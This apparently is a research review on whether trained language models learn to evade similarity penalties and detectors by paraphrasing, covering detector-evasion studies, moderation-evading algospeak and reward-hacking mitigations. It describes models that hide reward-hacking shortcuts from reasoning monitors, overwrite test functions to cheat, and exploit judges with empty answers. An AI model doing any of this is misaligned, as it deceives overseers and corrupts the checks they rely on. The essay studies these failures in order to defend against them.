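Another response is to train a detector on the kind of text it will have to judge. Wang and colleagues trained one on peer reviews of research papers, and it caught almost all unmodified AI-written reviews with a false positive rate of about 1%. At its standard threshold, it missed 41% of the reviews that DEPO had rewritten, up from 3% before rewriting. The general-purpose MAGE detector missed 94%. The specialised detector's AUROC was still about 0.99, so it ranked nearly all the rewrites above human reviews. A lower threshold could catch many of them, but a university or conference would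 have to know to lower it and check that false positives stayed rare.

Pedrotti and colleagues had mixed results with the same approach. After one round of training the text generators, their specialised classifier stayed almost perfect on scientific abstracts. On news, it stayed almost perfect on text from a Gemma model but dropped close to guessing on text from a Llama model. None of these generators had trained against the classifier, so specialised training data doesn't guarantee that a classifier will withstand even a general shift in style.

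Broader benchmarks make such gaps easier to find. RAID tests detectors across many subjects, language models and attacks, and Ranganath and Ramesh report that no detector in it held up against every attack. *Triospect* (2026) proposes a detector for varied attacks and adds a benchmark of texts rewritten by three commercial "humanizers", tools sold to make AI-written text look human.

Commercial detectors have also changed. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram 3.0 and GPTZero now separate human text, lightly assisted text and fully AI-written text instead of giving a single verdict. But in the paper's own test on research abstracts, both companies' detectors missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had gone through one commercial humanizer. Pangram has also released a technical report on version 4 (cited in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*,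 2026), so results for older versions may not describe the current product.

A paraphraser may not need a detector's feedback to evade it. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram often classify text from base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, as human-written. They lightly trained base models to paraphrase and applied them repeatedly, which balanced preserving meaning and evading detection better than the other methods they tested. These detectors seem to respond partly to traces of instruction training, which such paraphrasers can remove. Detectors that search a store of earlier outputs avoid this weakness because they compare content, though repeated paraphrasing can defeat them too.

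### When the score to be lowered measures meaning

The very low detection rates in these studies are weak evidence of how easily a policy could evade a similarity penalty. Keeping a text's meaning doesn't make a detector of AI-written text more likely to flag it, but it should keep a similarity penalty high unless the embedding model fails to recognize the paraphrase.

StealthRL mostly exposed errors in embedding similarity that would not help a model avoid a similarity penalty. Many of its rewrites lost content but stayed close to the original in embedding space. A penalty with a threshold of 0.80 would still reduce the reward for an output with a similarity of 0.90, even if the unwanted content were gone.

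The evasion-only policy in Wang and colleagues' study is closer to what a designer should worry about. Its rewrites averaged 0.06 lower on BERTScore than plain paraphrases while apparently keeping the meaning. Its reward did not favour a low BERTScore, so the drop was a side effect of avoiding the detector. A policy rewarded directly for lowering BERTScore could presumably lower it further, but how much further is unknown. A penalty with a threshold of 0.70 might still catch nearly everything the evasion-only policy wrote.

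Evasion learned against one embedding model might not work on another. StealthRL also evaded two detectors it wasn't trained against, but DEPO's results were less consistent. On the second set of texts, its policy trained against RADAR evaded the MAGE detector only 19% of the time, compared with 86% for the policy trained against MAGE. Embedding models may be more alike than these detectors, since those in Frias's tests shared a weakness to heavy rewording. Low similarity scores from two embedding models therefore wouldn't prove that the content was gone.

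The paraphrasers were also asked to reword the original text, so faithful rewording was already their most likely output. These experiments can therefore show which rewordings training can find, but not whether a policy that could also change the subject would reword instead. None of these studies ran the more direct test, which would keep the same set-up, reward the paraphraser for low embedding similarity to the original, and measure mutual entailment with a model not used in training.

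## Evidence from systems and platforms in use

Platform studies show that people often reword text to get past automatic filters, and one of Google's training runs shows that a model can mention a behaviour less while doing it more. Neither shows a language model learning to paraphrase around a similarity penalty.

Observing platforms in use has some advantages over the experiments described so far. No researcher has chosen a reward that favours evasion, and people caught by a filter can lose an audience or advertising income. But outsiders have no unfiltered platform for comparison, rarely have an embedding score for the reworded text, and often don't know what the filter removes. A researcher interviewed by the University of Illinois pointed out that there are no public statistics on how TikTok moderates posts.

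### Training on written reasoning at Google

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of a shortcut, such as a plan to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in the forum post series *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected the reward. The run was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

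This case has a control, which is unusual for evidence from a developer's own training. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so scoring the reasoning probably caused the drop.

The model's text could change while its behaviour stayed the same, because the model could delete a mention of a shortcut without changing its solution. In the earlier worked example, avoiding the unwanted content halved the task reward, which favoured paraphrase. Here, leaving out the mention probably barely reduced the reward. The model also already took some shortcuts without mentioning them, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce.

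A shortcut that a model takes without mentioning it in its reasoning isn't a paraphrase, because no text restates the plan in other words. An entailment check would have nothing to compare. If a similarity penalty on the final output makes a policy stop writing Alice Green's address, the penalty has worked, but Google's developers cared about the shortcut itself and the reasoning was only a way to spot it.

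Some rewording may also have happened. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. Openly mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only 10%, while hacking words fell by 61%. The model may have discussed each shortcut more briefly, written less about shortcuts it decided against, or described them in words that the count didn't include. Only the last is paraphrase, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

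*CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the reward improved models when optimisation was light. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers' ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile.

### Eating-disorder tags on Instagram

The best-known study of rewording under moderation is *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016), which covers 2.5 million Instagram posts made between 2011 and 2014 by communities that present eating disorders as a way of life. Instagram had blocked searches for several of their tags and put warnings on others, and users responded by changing the spelling. The study's title respells "thigh gap". *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) gives a simpler example, in which #proana became #proanaa.

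According to the summary of the study in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026), the communities that adopted these variants grew even stronger. This doesn't show that the new spellings caused the growth, since the most committed communities may have been the most likely both to grow and to work around a ban.

Adding a letter to a tag gets it past a filter that looks for the exact tag, much as small changes in spelling and spacing got past the filters for memorised text. This is weak evidence about embedding scores, which may barely change after a small misspelling or may drop sharply, as BERTScore can when letters are replaced with lookalikes.

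*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* reports that by 2018 some users were avoiding hashtags and other textual clues altogether. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos that use sound and images in place of text, including pictures of deer and fawns that romanticise frailty. These users did roughly what Google's model did, removing the evidence from the text while continuing the behaviour. A text-embedding penalty would miss this too, however well it recognised paraphrases.

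### Coded words in video captions

People change their wording to get past automatic moderation, a practice usually called "algospeak". *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) sorts examples by how they work. Some disguise the form of a word by adding spaces ("sm o ke cr a ck"), imitating a mispronunciation ("droogs" for "drugs") or spelling out similar sounds ("leg booty" for "LGBT"). Others use a different expression, such as "unalive" for "dead" or "alphabet mafia" for the LGBTQ+ community, and only these come close to paraphrase.

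Zhao measured algospeak in 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Creators often alter a word in the caption but leave the spoken narration unchanged. In one caption, the letter L replaced the second character of the word for "elf".

Zhao extracted the captions with image-recognition software, had GPT-4o suggest the original words and checked the suggestions by hand. This produced a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. About 80% of the creators altered words. They often disguised terms for violence and crime. They also often disguised "first" and "most", because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims.

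Because viewers can hear the original word in the narration, this is unusually good evidence that people change their text while keeping its meaning. But Zhao counted only the replacement of Chinese characters with Latin letters. Calling the police "Uncle Hat", which is much more like a paraphrase, was too hard to detect reliably. The 80% is therefore a lower bound for algospeak among these creators, not an estimate of how many paraphrase. Film retellings are also full of violence and sex, so creators in other genres may alter fewer words.

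The study also can't show whether the changes worked. Zhao argues that creators respond more to what they believe about moderation than to what platforms moderate. Videos with built-in advertisements had fewer altered words overall, even though their creators had money at stake. In those videos, creators altered more words on topics covered by explicit warnings and fewer on other topics. Creators therefore adjust to the threats they know about, but they can also keep altering words that no filter would block.

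People don't always use odd spellings to evade moderation. In *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction*, Bouzoubaa, Guo and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,333 drug-related hashtags on TikTok and concluded that most of the activity came from people forming communities, not from widespread evasion. Of the 351 videos they examined, 33.9% were about recovery, 28.2% were satirical, and only 26% showed drugs.

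Their method would have missed some successful evasion. They collected up to 1,000 of the videos TikTok made visible for each of 585 known hashtags, kept only videos with at least two of these hashtags, and dropped hashtags with few links to others. A newly invented code could easily fail these tests, and a video that TikTok had already removed could not appear. Any study of real platforms has a similar problem, because wording that a filter doesn't recognise is often hard for researchers to find too.

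### Whether disguised text can still be understood

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, avoided this problem by writing the disguised text themselves. They took 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised one to five of the most revealing words in each, using seven methods, which produced 700 texts. They then tested whether seven language models could recognize each text as misinformation and, separately, whether the models could recover the original words.

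More disguise generally made both tasks harder. The table shows the estimated number of altered words at which Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell to half:

| Kind of change | Detecting misinformation | Recovering the words |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Respelling as another word | 3.3 | Over 5 |
| Paraphrase | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Abbreviation | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Emoji | Over 5 | 2.7 |
| Respelling by sound | Over 5 | Over 5 |

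To evade detection and still be understood, a disguise needs a lower number in the first column than in the second. Respelling a word as another word clearly worked on Claude and worked to some extent on three of the other six models. With paraphrases and code words, all seven models stopped recovering the original words before they stopped detecting the misinformation.

The test of understanding makes faithful paraphrase look much less understandable than it is, because it required recovering the original words with a match of at least 95%. A reader who sees "physician" can't know whether the original was "doctor", but loses none of the meaning. The result therefore doesn't show that paraphrase is a poor way to evade a filter.

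The detection results are also ambiguous. One emoji version of a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen replaced "oxygen" with an ice cream emoji and "die" with a steam engine emoji. A model that no longer labels this text misinformation may be correct, because the original claim may be lost. An entailment check would have helped separate successful disguises from changes in meaning. Both tests used only models, so the results don't show how an online audience would read the disguised text.

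### How far people resemble a trained policy

Fillies and colleagues express a writer's problem as choosing the amount of disguise d that maximises

U(d)·(1 − D(d))

where U(d) is the share of readers who understand the message and D(d) is the chance that the filter detects it. Suppose a light disguise leaves the message clear to 90% of readers but the filter catches it 80% of the time. The product is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. If a heavier disguise lowers these figures to 70% and 30%, the product rises to 0.49. With the heaviest disguise, the filter catches nothing but only 10% of readers understand, so the product falls to 0.10. The writer does best with the middle option.

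A similarity penalty has no term like U(d), so a policy resembles the writer only when its task reward comes from conveying the unwanted content. Wen and colleagues, for example, rewarded a model for implied toxicity.

Companies that sell tools for disguising AI-written text have a commercial reason to care about U(d), since their customers presumably want the rewritten text to keep its content. But the detectors these tools are meant to evade don't measure meaning.

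A person can invent a euphemism after one removed post or copy one from a friend, whereas a policy can reinforce only what it happens to produce. But the policy receives a score for every output, while creators often have to guess why a platform suppressed a post. The policy could therefore find weaknesses in a particular embedding model that no person would notice.

Coded words such as "unalive" work only because many viewers have learned what they mean. If a policy invented its own code, a grader that didn't understand it would give no credit for the content. Ordinary paraphrase doesn't have that drawback, so a policy rewarded for conveying the content would probably learn to paraphrase before it learned to use a code.

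## Experiments on preventing exploitation of a penalty

Several changes to training can delay reward hacking, and a few prevented it throughout the experiment. Most of these experiments used reward models, language-model judges or code tests, so their implications for similarity penalties are largely inferred.

### Updating the penalty during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested Dynalize, a method that adds new penalties as exploits appear. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 200 steps against a reward model that predicts human preferences, once for clinical counselling and once for short stories. Every five steps, another language model read 32 outputs with their scores, looked for bad habits that seemed to earn high scores, and wrote at most one new penalty in plain language.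 A smaller model checked every output against the current list, and training subtracted 0.5 for each penalty that applied. The system dropped a penalty once no output triggered it.

Separate benchmarks measured the quality of the outputs, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories:

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
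| Counselling, evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, quality peaked and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. With evolving penalties, quality peaked higher and fell less than half as much by step 200. Even that smaller drop may be partly noise, since the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates the true peak. About half of the late gain in counselling came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases. That criterion is close to what the penalties targeted, but the other four improved too.

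Without the penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". When penalties were used, the system added one at step 25 for explaining the science behind an exercise unasked. It added more for much the same habit at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177, although a separate check was supposed to reject duplicates. The policy may have moved to variants of the habit that the earlier descriptions didn't cover, or the check may have missed the overlap.

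Baldo and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model would make the evolving penalties unnecessary. They added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the discovered habits to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. A new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly through different habits, and the evolving penalties still helped. The work on retraining toxicity classifiers didn't include this step of training a new policy against the improved classifier. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons was about 78.5% both before and after retraining, so measuring it didn't reveal that either version could be exploited.

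The method's main drawback is that it requires an extra judgement of all 512 outputs at every step. It also has no effect on a habit until that habit has appeared in several outputs.

### Limiting what an exploit can earn

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, limited the reward a model could get from an exploit. Their method, DIVER, gives a mathematics answer a bonus for differing in wording or formulas from other answers to the same problem. It caps the bonus, reduces its weight during training, and applies it only to correct answers.

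When wrong answers could also earn the bonus, responses became much longer and accuracy fell. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Restricting the bonus to correct answers prevented both problems. The average mathematics score was then 42.3 to 43.1, compared with 40.7 for similar training with no bonus. Hu and colleagues didn't test the cap or the falling weight separately, so it isn't clear whether either helped.

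DIVER also offers a proof that the bonus cannot change which policy is best, but the guarantee doesn't apply. The standard result behind it requires the bonuses to cancel out by the end of an answer, and DIVER's bonuses add up to the answer's diversity score.

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't stop every exploit either. Li and colleagues used the same restriction when they rewarded a policy for new word sequences, and the policy padded its correct answers.

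### Subtracting a penalty or dropping the output

When a monitor flags an output, a designer can subtract a penalty from its reward or exclude the output from training. *Steering RL Training* compares the two, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved programming problems and could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. With no intervention, the trained model cheated on 79% of test problems.

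With a perfect monitor, a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution cut cheating to about zero, and dropping flagged outputs cut it to 0.9%. Dropping an output removes the reward for cheating but doesn't discourage related behaviour. The models kept trying to overwrite the tests, increasingly often, even when their solutions were correct.

The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. One was a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, which was about 80% accurate during training. With it, the penalty prevented cheating in all three runs, while dropping outputs failed in one of three. Another was a language-model judge that was right only about half the time, though it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. With the judge, dropping outputs failed in two of three runs, while the penalty still gave some protection. However, the penalty also discouraged good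 code that the monitor wrongly flagged. At the same monitor accuracy, coding scores were about 2.3 percentage points higher with dropped outputs than with the penalty.

In one run, the penalty for cheating was too small. The monitor was 90% accurate, and an honest but failed solution earned 0.5 for correct formatting. Cheating earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, an average of 0.8, so training reinforced cheating over honest failure. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the share of cheating that the monitor catches, which here is 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3.

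This calculation works only if the policy can't predict what the monitor will miss. The researchers made the 90% monitor by flipping some of a perfect monitor's labels, so its errors presumably had no pattern to learn. An embedding model misses particular wordings, and a policy can learn to use them. If the policy used only those wordings, the embedding model would catch nothing, and no penalty would be large enough.

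Policies showed some signs of learning the weaknesses of the probe and the judge. The judge was less accurate on long responses, and in one run responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens as cheating spread. Across the runs where cheating became common, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily show evasion, because a monitor that is worse at recognising cheating than honest code will become less accurate as cheating increases, even if each cheat is as easy to recognise as before.

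### Constraining the update

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests penalising large gradients instead of using a KL penalty. This steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy would change the reward sharply. The paper argues that exploits are often found at such peaks.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K with a small language model as the judge. Its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when training used neither a KL penalty nor gradient regularisation. In a similar run, a smaller model had learned to fool the judge by adding brackets and HTML tags. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on general instructions beat reference answers 44.2% of the time with neither constraint, 52.8%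 with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation increased the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating outputs.

The paper warns that the method could favour a wrong answer if the reward around it is flat. A thresholded similarity penalty may create this problem, though nobody has tested it. Evasive paraphrases with similarity below τ could form a wide plateau instead of a narrow peak, and gradient regularisation would then do little to discourage them.

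*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts updates to directions taken from training without hacking. This delayed the exploitation of shortcuts in mathematics. Like the KL and chi-squared penalties, this method does not distinguish new content from new wording.

### How large the gain from rewording must be

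*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven failed attempts to produce reward hacking in a model with half a billion parameters. The author first taught the model to play Wordle, a game in which coloured tiles show which letters of a guess are in a secret word, and then rewarded it for the tiles instead of for solving the game. None of the seven policies ended up both scoring higher on the flawed reward and playing worse.

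The author attributes this mainly to the small reward for exploiting the flaw. In the early versions, collecting tiles on purpose earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than playing well. For the last two attempts, the author added up the tiles over all turns and gave more credit for letters in the wrong place. This raised the advantage to about 1.2 above the roughly 2 that a fast solver earned. Hacking still didn't last, even in the final attempt, which had no KL penalty, so the small reward can't be the whole explanation.

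The training may have been too short. The account of the sixth attempt ends at group 100, which is only 800 games at eight games per group. The author reports that the policy briefly learned to prolong its games, averaging 5.38 and then 6.00 turns around groups 60 to 80, before falling back to 3.75. But each average may come from a single group, since the three figures match totals of 43, 48 and 30 turns over eight games. All the games in a group share one secret word, so a hard word could explain the rise.

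The final evaluation might also have missed some hacking, because it averaged the tile score over turns, whereas the last policies were rewarded for the total. The seventh policy solved the same share of games as before but more slowly. Rewarding the total encourages slower solving, though the change was small enough to be noise.

Whether and when a policy learns to exploit a reward depends on more than the reward's size. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added the same bonus of 0.5 for irrelevant features such as particular words or self-praise. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight runs. It never began in the other two, probably because the policy rarely produced the feature. Hacking tended to start earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers. A faithful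 paraphrase keeps most of what made the original answer good, so a policy might also learn early to paraphrase around a similarity penalty.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how common an exploit has to be for a model to learn it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against judges that wrongly accept certain empty answers, such as a lone "{". For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. No exploit began to spread at a rate below 1.92 accepted outputs per training step of 256, or 0.75%.

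Exploitation occurred only when the model's preparatory fine-tuning included empty answers. The original model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and runs without this preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Blocking one kind of empty answer with a rule didn't solve the problem, because the policy exploited another kind in all four runs with such a rule.

In the earlier worked example, the heavy paraphrase starts at 1% of outputs, so it would be just common enough by this standard. The 0.75% level is about 55 times the 1 in 7,400 that would eventually be enough, so a short run could miss many exploits. But the 0.75% level isn't a safe limit, because Lyu and colleagues found that the time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to the product, so a run ten times as long might find exploits a tenth as common. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the learning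 rate, the number of samples and the order of the training tasks also affect when hacking begins.

There is no fixed minimum gain that rewording must produce to influence training, because many versions of GRPO divide rewards by their spread within a group. Suppose eight outputs have the same task reward, and seven incur the same penalty while the eighth avoids it. The eighth scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, whether the penalty is 0.04 or 4. If half the outputs solve the task and half don't, a difference of 0.04 has little effect. A small gain from rewording therefore matters most when the outputs are otherwise equally good.

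A designer could estimate the risk before training by sampling the starting policy, having a separate judge pick out the outputs that keep the unwanted content, and counting how many of those score below the similarity threshold. A comparable audit by Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5% of the outputs in one training run. Nobody has tried this kind of audit with a similarity penalty.

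### Options for a similarity penalty

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) trained models with an embedding-similarity penalty. The models had to reason before answering medical exam questions, and the penalty was meant to stop them from stating the answer instead of reasoning. It was based on the highest cosine similarity between the reasoning and any phrase on a list that included "the correct answer is", and it applied only when that similarity was above a threshold. A second penalty applied when a model wrote too many words before its reasoning.

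With these penalties, the share of responses that broke either rule fell from 23% to 5% for a Qwen model and from 11% to 6% for a Llama model. On questions from another benchmark, it fell from 45% to 20% for Qwen but rose from 32% to 36% for Llama. The similarity penalty probably contributed little, because in the paper's breakdown by rule, at most 1% of responses broke the similarity rule even without the penalties, while 13% broke the length rule. Tarek and Beheshti also used embedding similarity to count violations, so they might have missed answers leaked in unfamiliar words.

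The other options have mostly been tried with different rewards:

| Option | Tested with an embedding penalty | Tested with other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Several scoring models | No | Yes, and hacking still occurred |
| A separate embedding model for checking | Only without training | Other held-out measures revealed hacking |
| Entailment check or language-model judge in the reward | No | Yes, with mixed results |
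| Nearest-neighbour references | Yes, against repetition | Yes, with word overlap |
| Stepped instead of graded scores | No | Yes, and hacking began later |

Using several embedding models helps only if they miss different paraphrases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more reward models brings the trained policy closer to the best one if their errors cancel out, but any bias they share remains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) averaged four language models' judgements of arithmetic answers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had with one judge. For a similarity penalty, taking the highest score would probably work better than averaging, because a paraphrase would then have to score low on every model. It would also penalise more harmless text, and each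 model would need its own threshold. Heavy rewording could still score low on all of them, since Frias's models shared that weakness.

Paraphrases could also evade an embedding model held out for checking, so an entailment check or a judge that looks for the unwanted content is a better choice. A held-out check can show when to stop training, but it doesn't remove the model's incentive to paraphrase.

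If the judge were part of the reward, an output could escape the penalty only if the judge found that the content was gone, much as DIVER gives its bonus only for correct answers. The policy might then exploit the judge, but judges differ greatly in how easy they are to fool. Lyu and colleagues audited one judge that accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and another that accepted each of 14 kinds of empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems and that no policy learned to exploit.

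A reliable check may not need to cover every output. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer for 1% of prompts, accuracy fell only slightly instead of collapsing. Their reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability that the answer was correct, so a confident rejection could lower the reward sharply. A thresholded similarity penalty is capped, so an occasional check would probably need a much larger penalty of its own.

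Nearest-neighbour references have the most direct support, since they improved results in the experiments on repetition. They could also be combined with the idea behind Dynalize, though this is untested. A judge would look for paraphrases of b among the outputs and add them to the list of texts to avoid, and the penalty would use the highest similarity to any text on the list. Each addition should also discourage similar rewordings, but a longer list would penalize more harmless text on the same subject.

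The evidence on graded penalties is indirect. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a model for empathetic conversation, replacing a graded preference score with a win or loss gave better results and delayed reward hacking. A hard cut-off on similarity might also delay rewording, but it didn't prevent rewording in the worked example.
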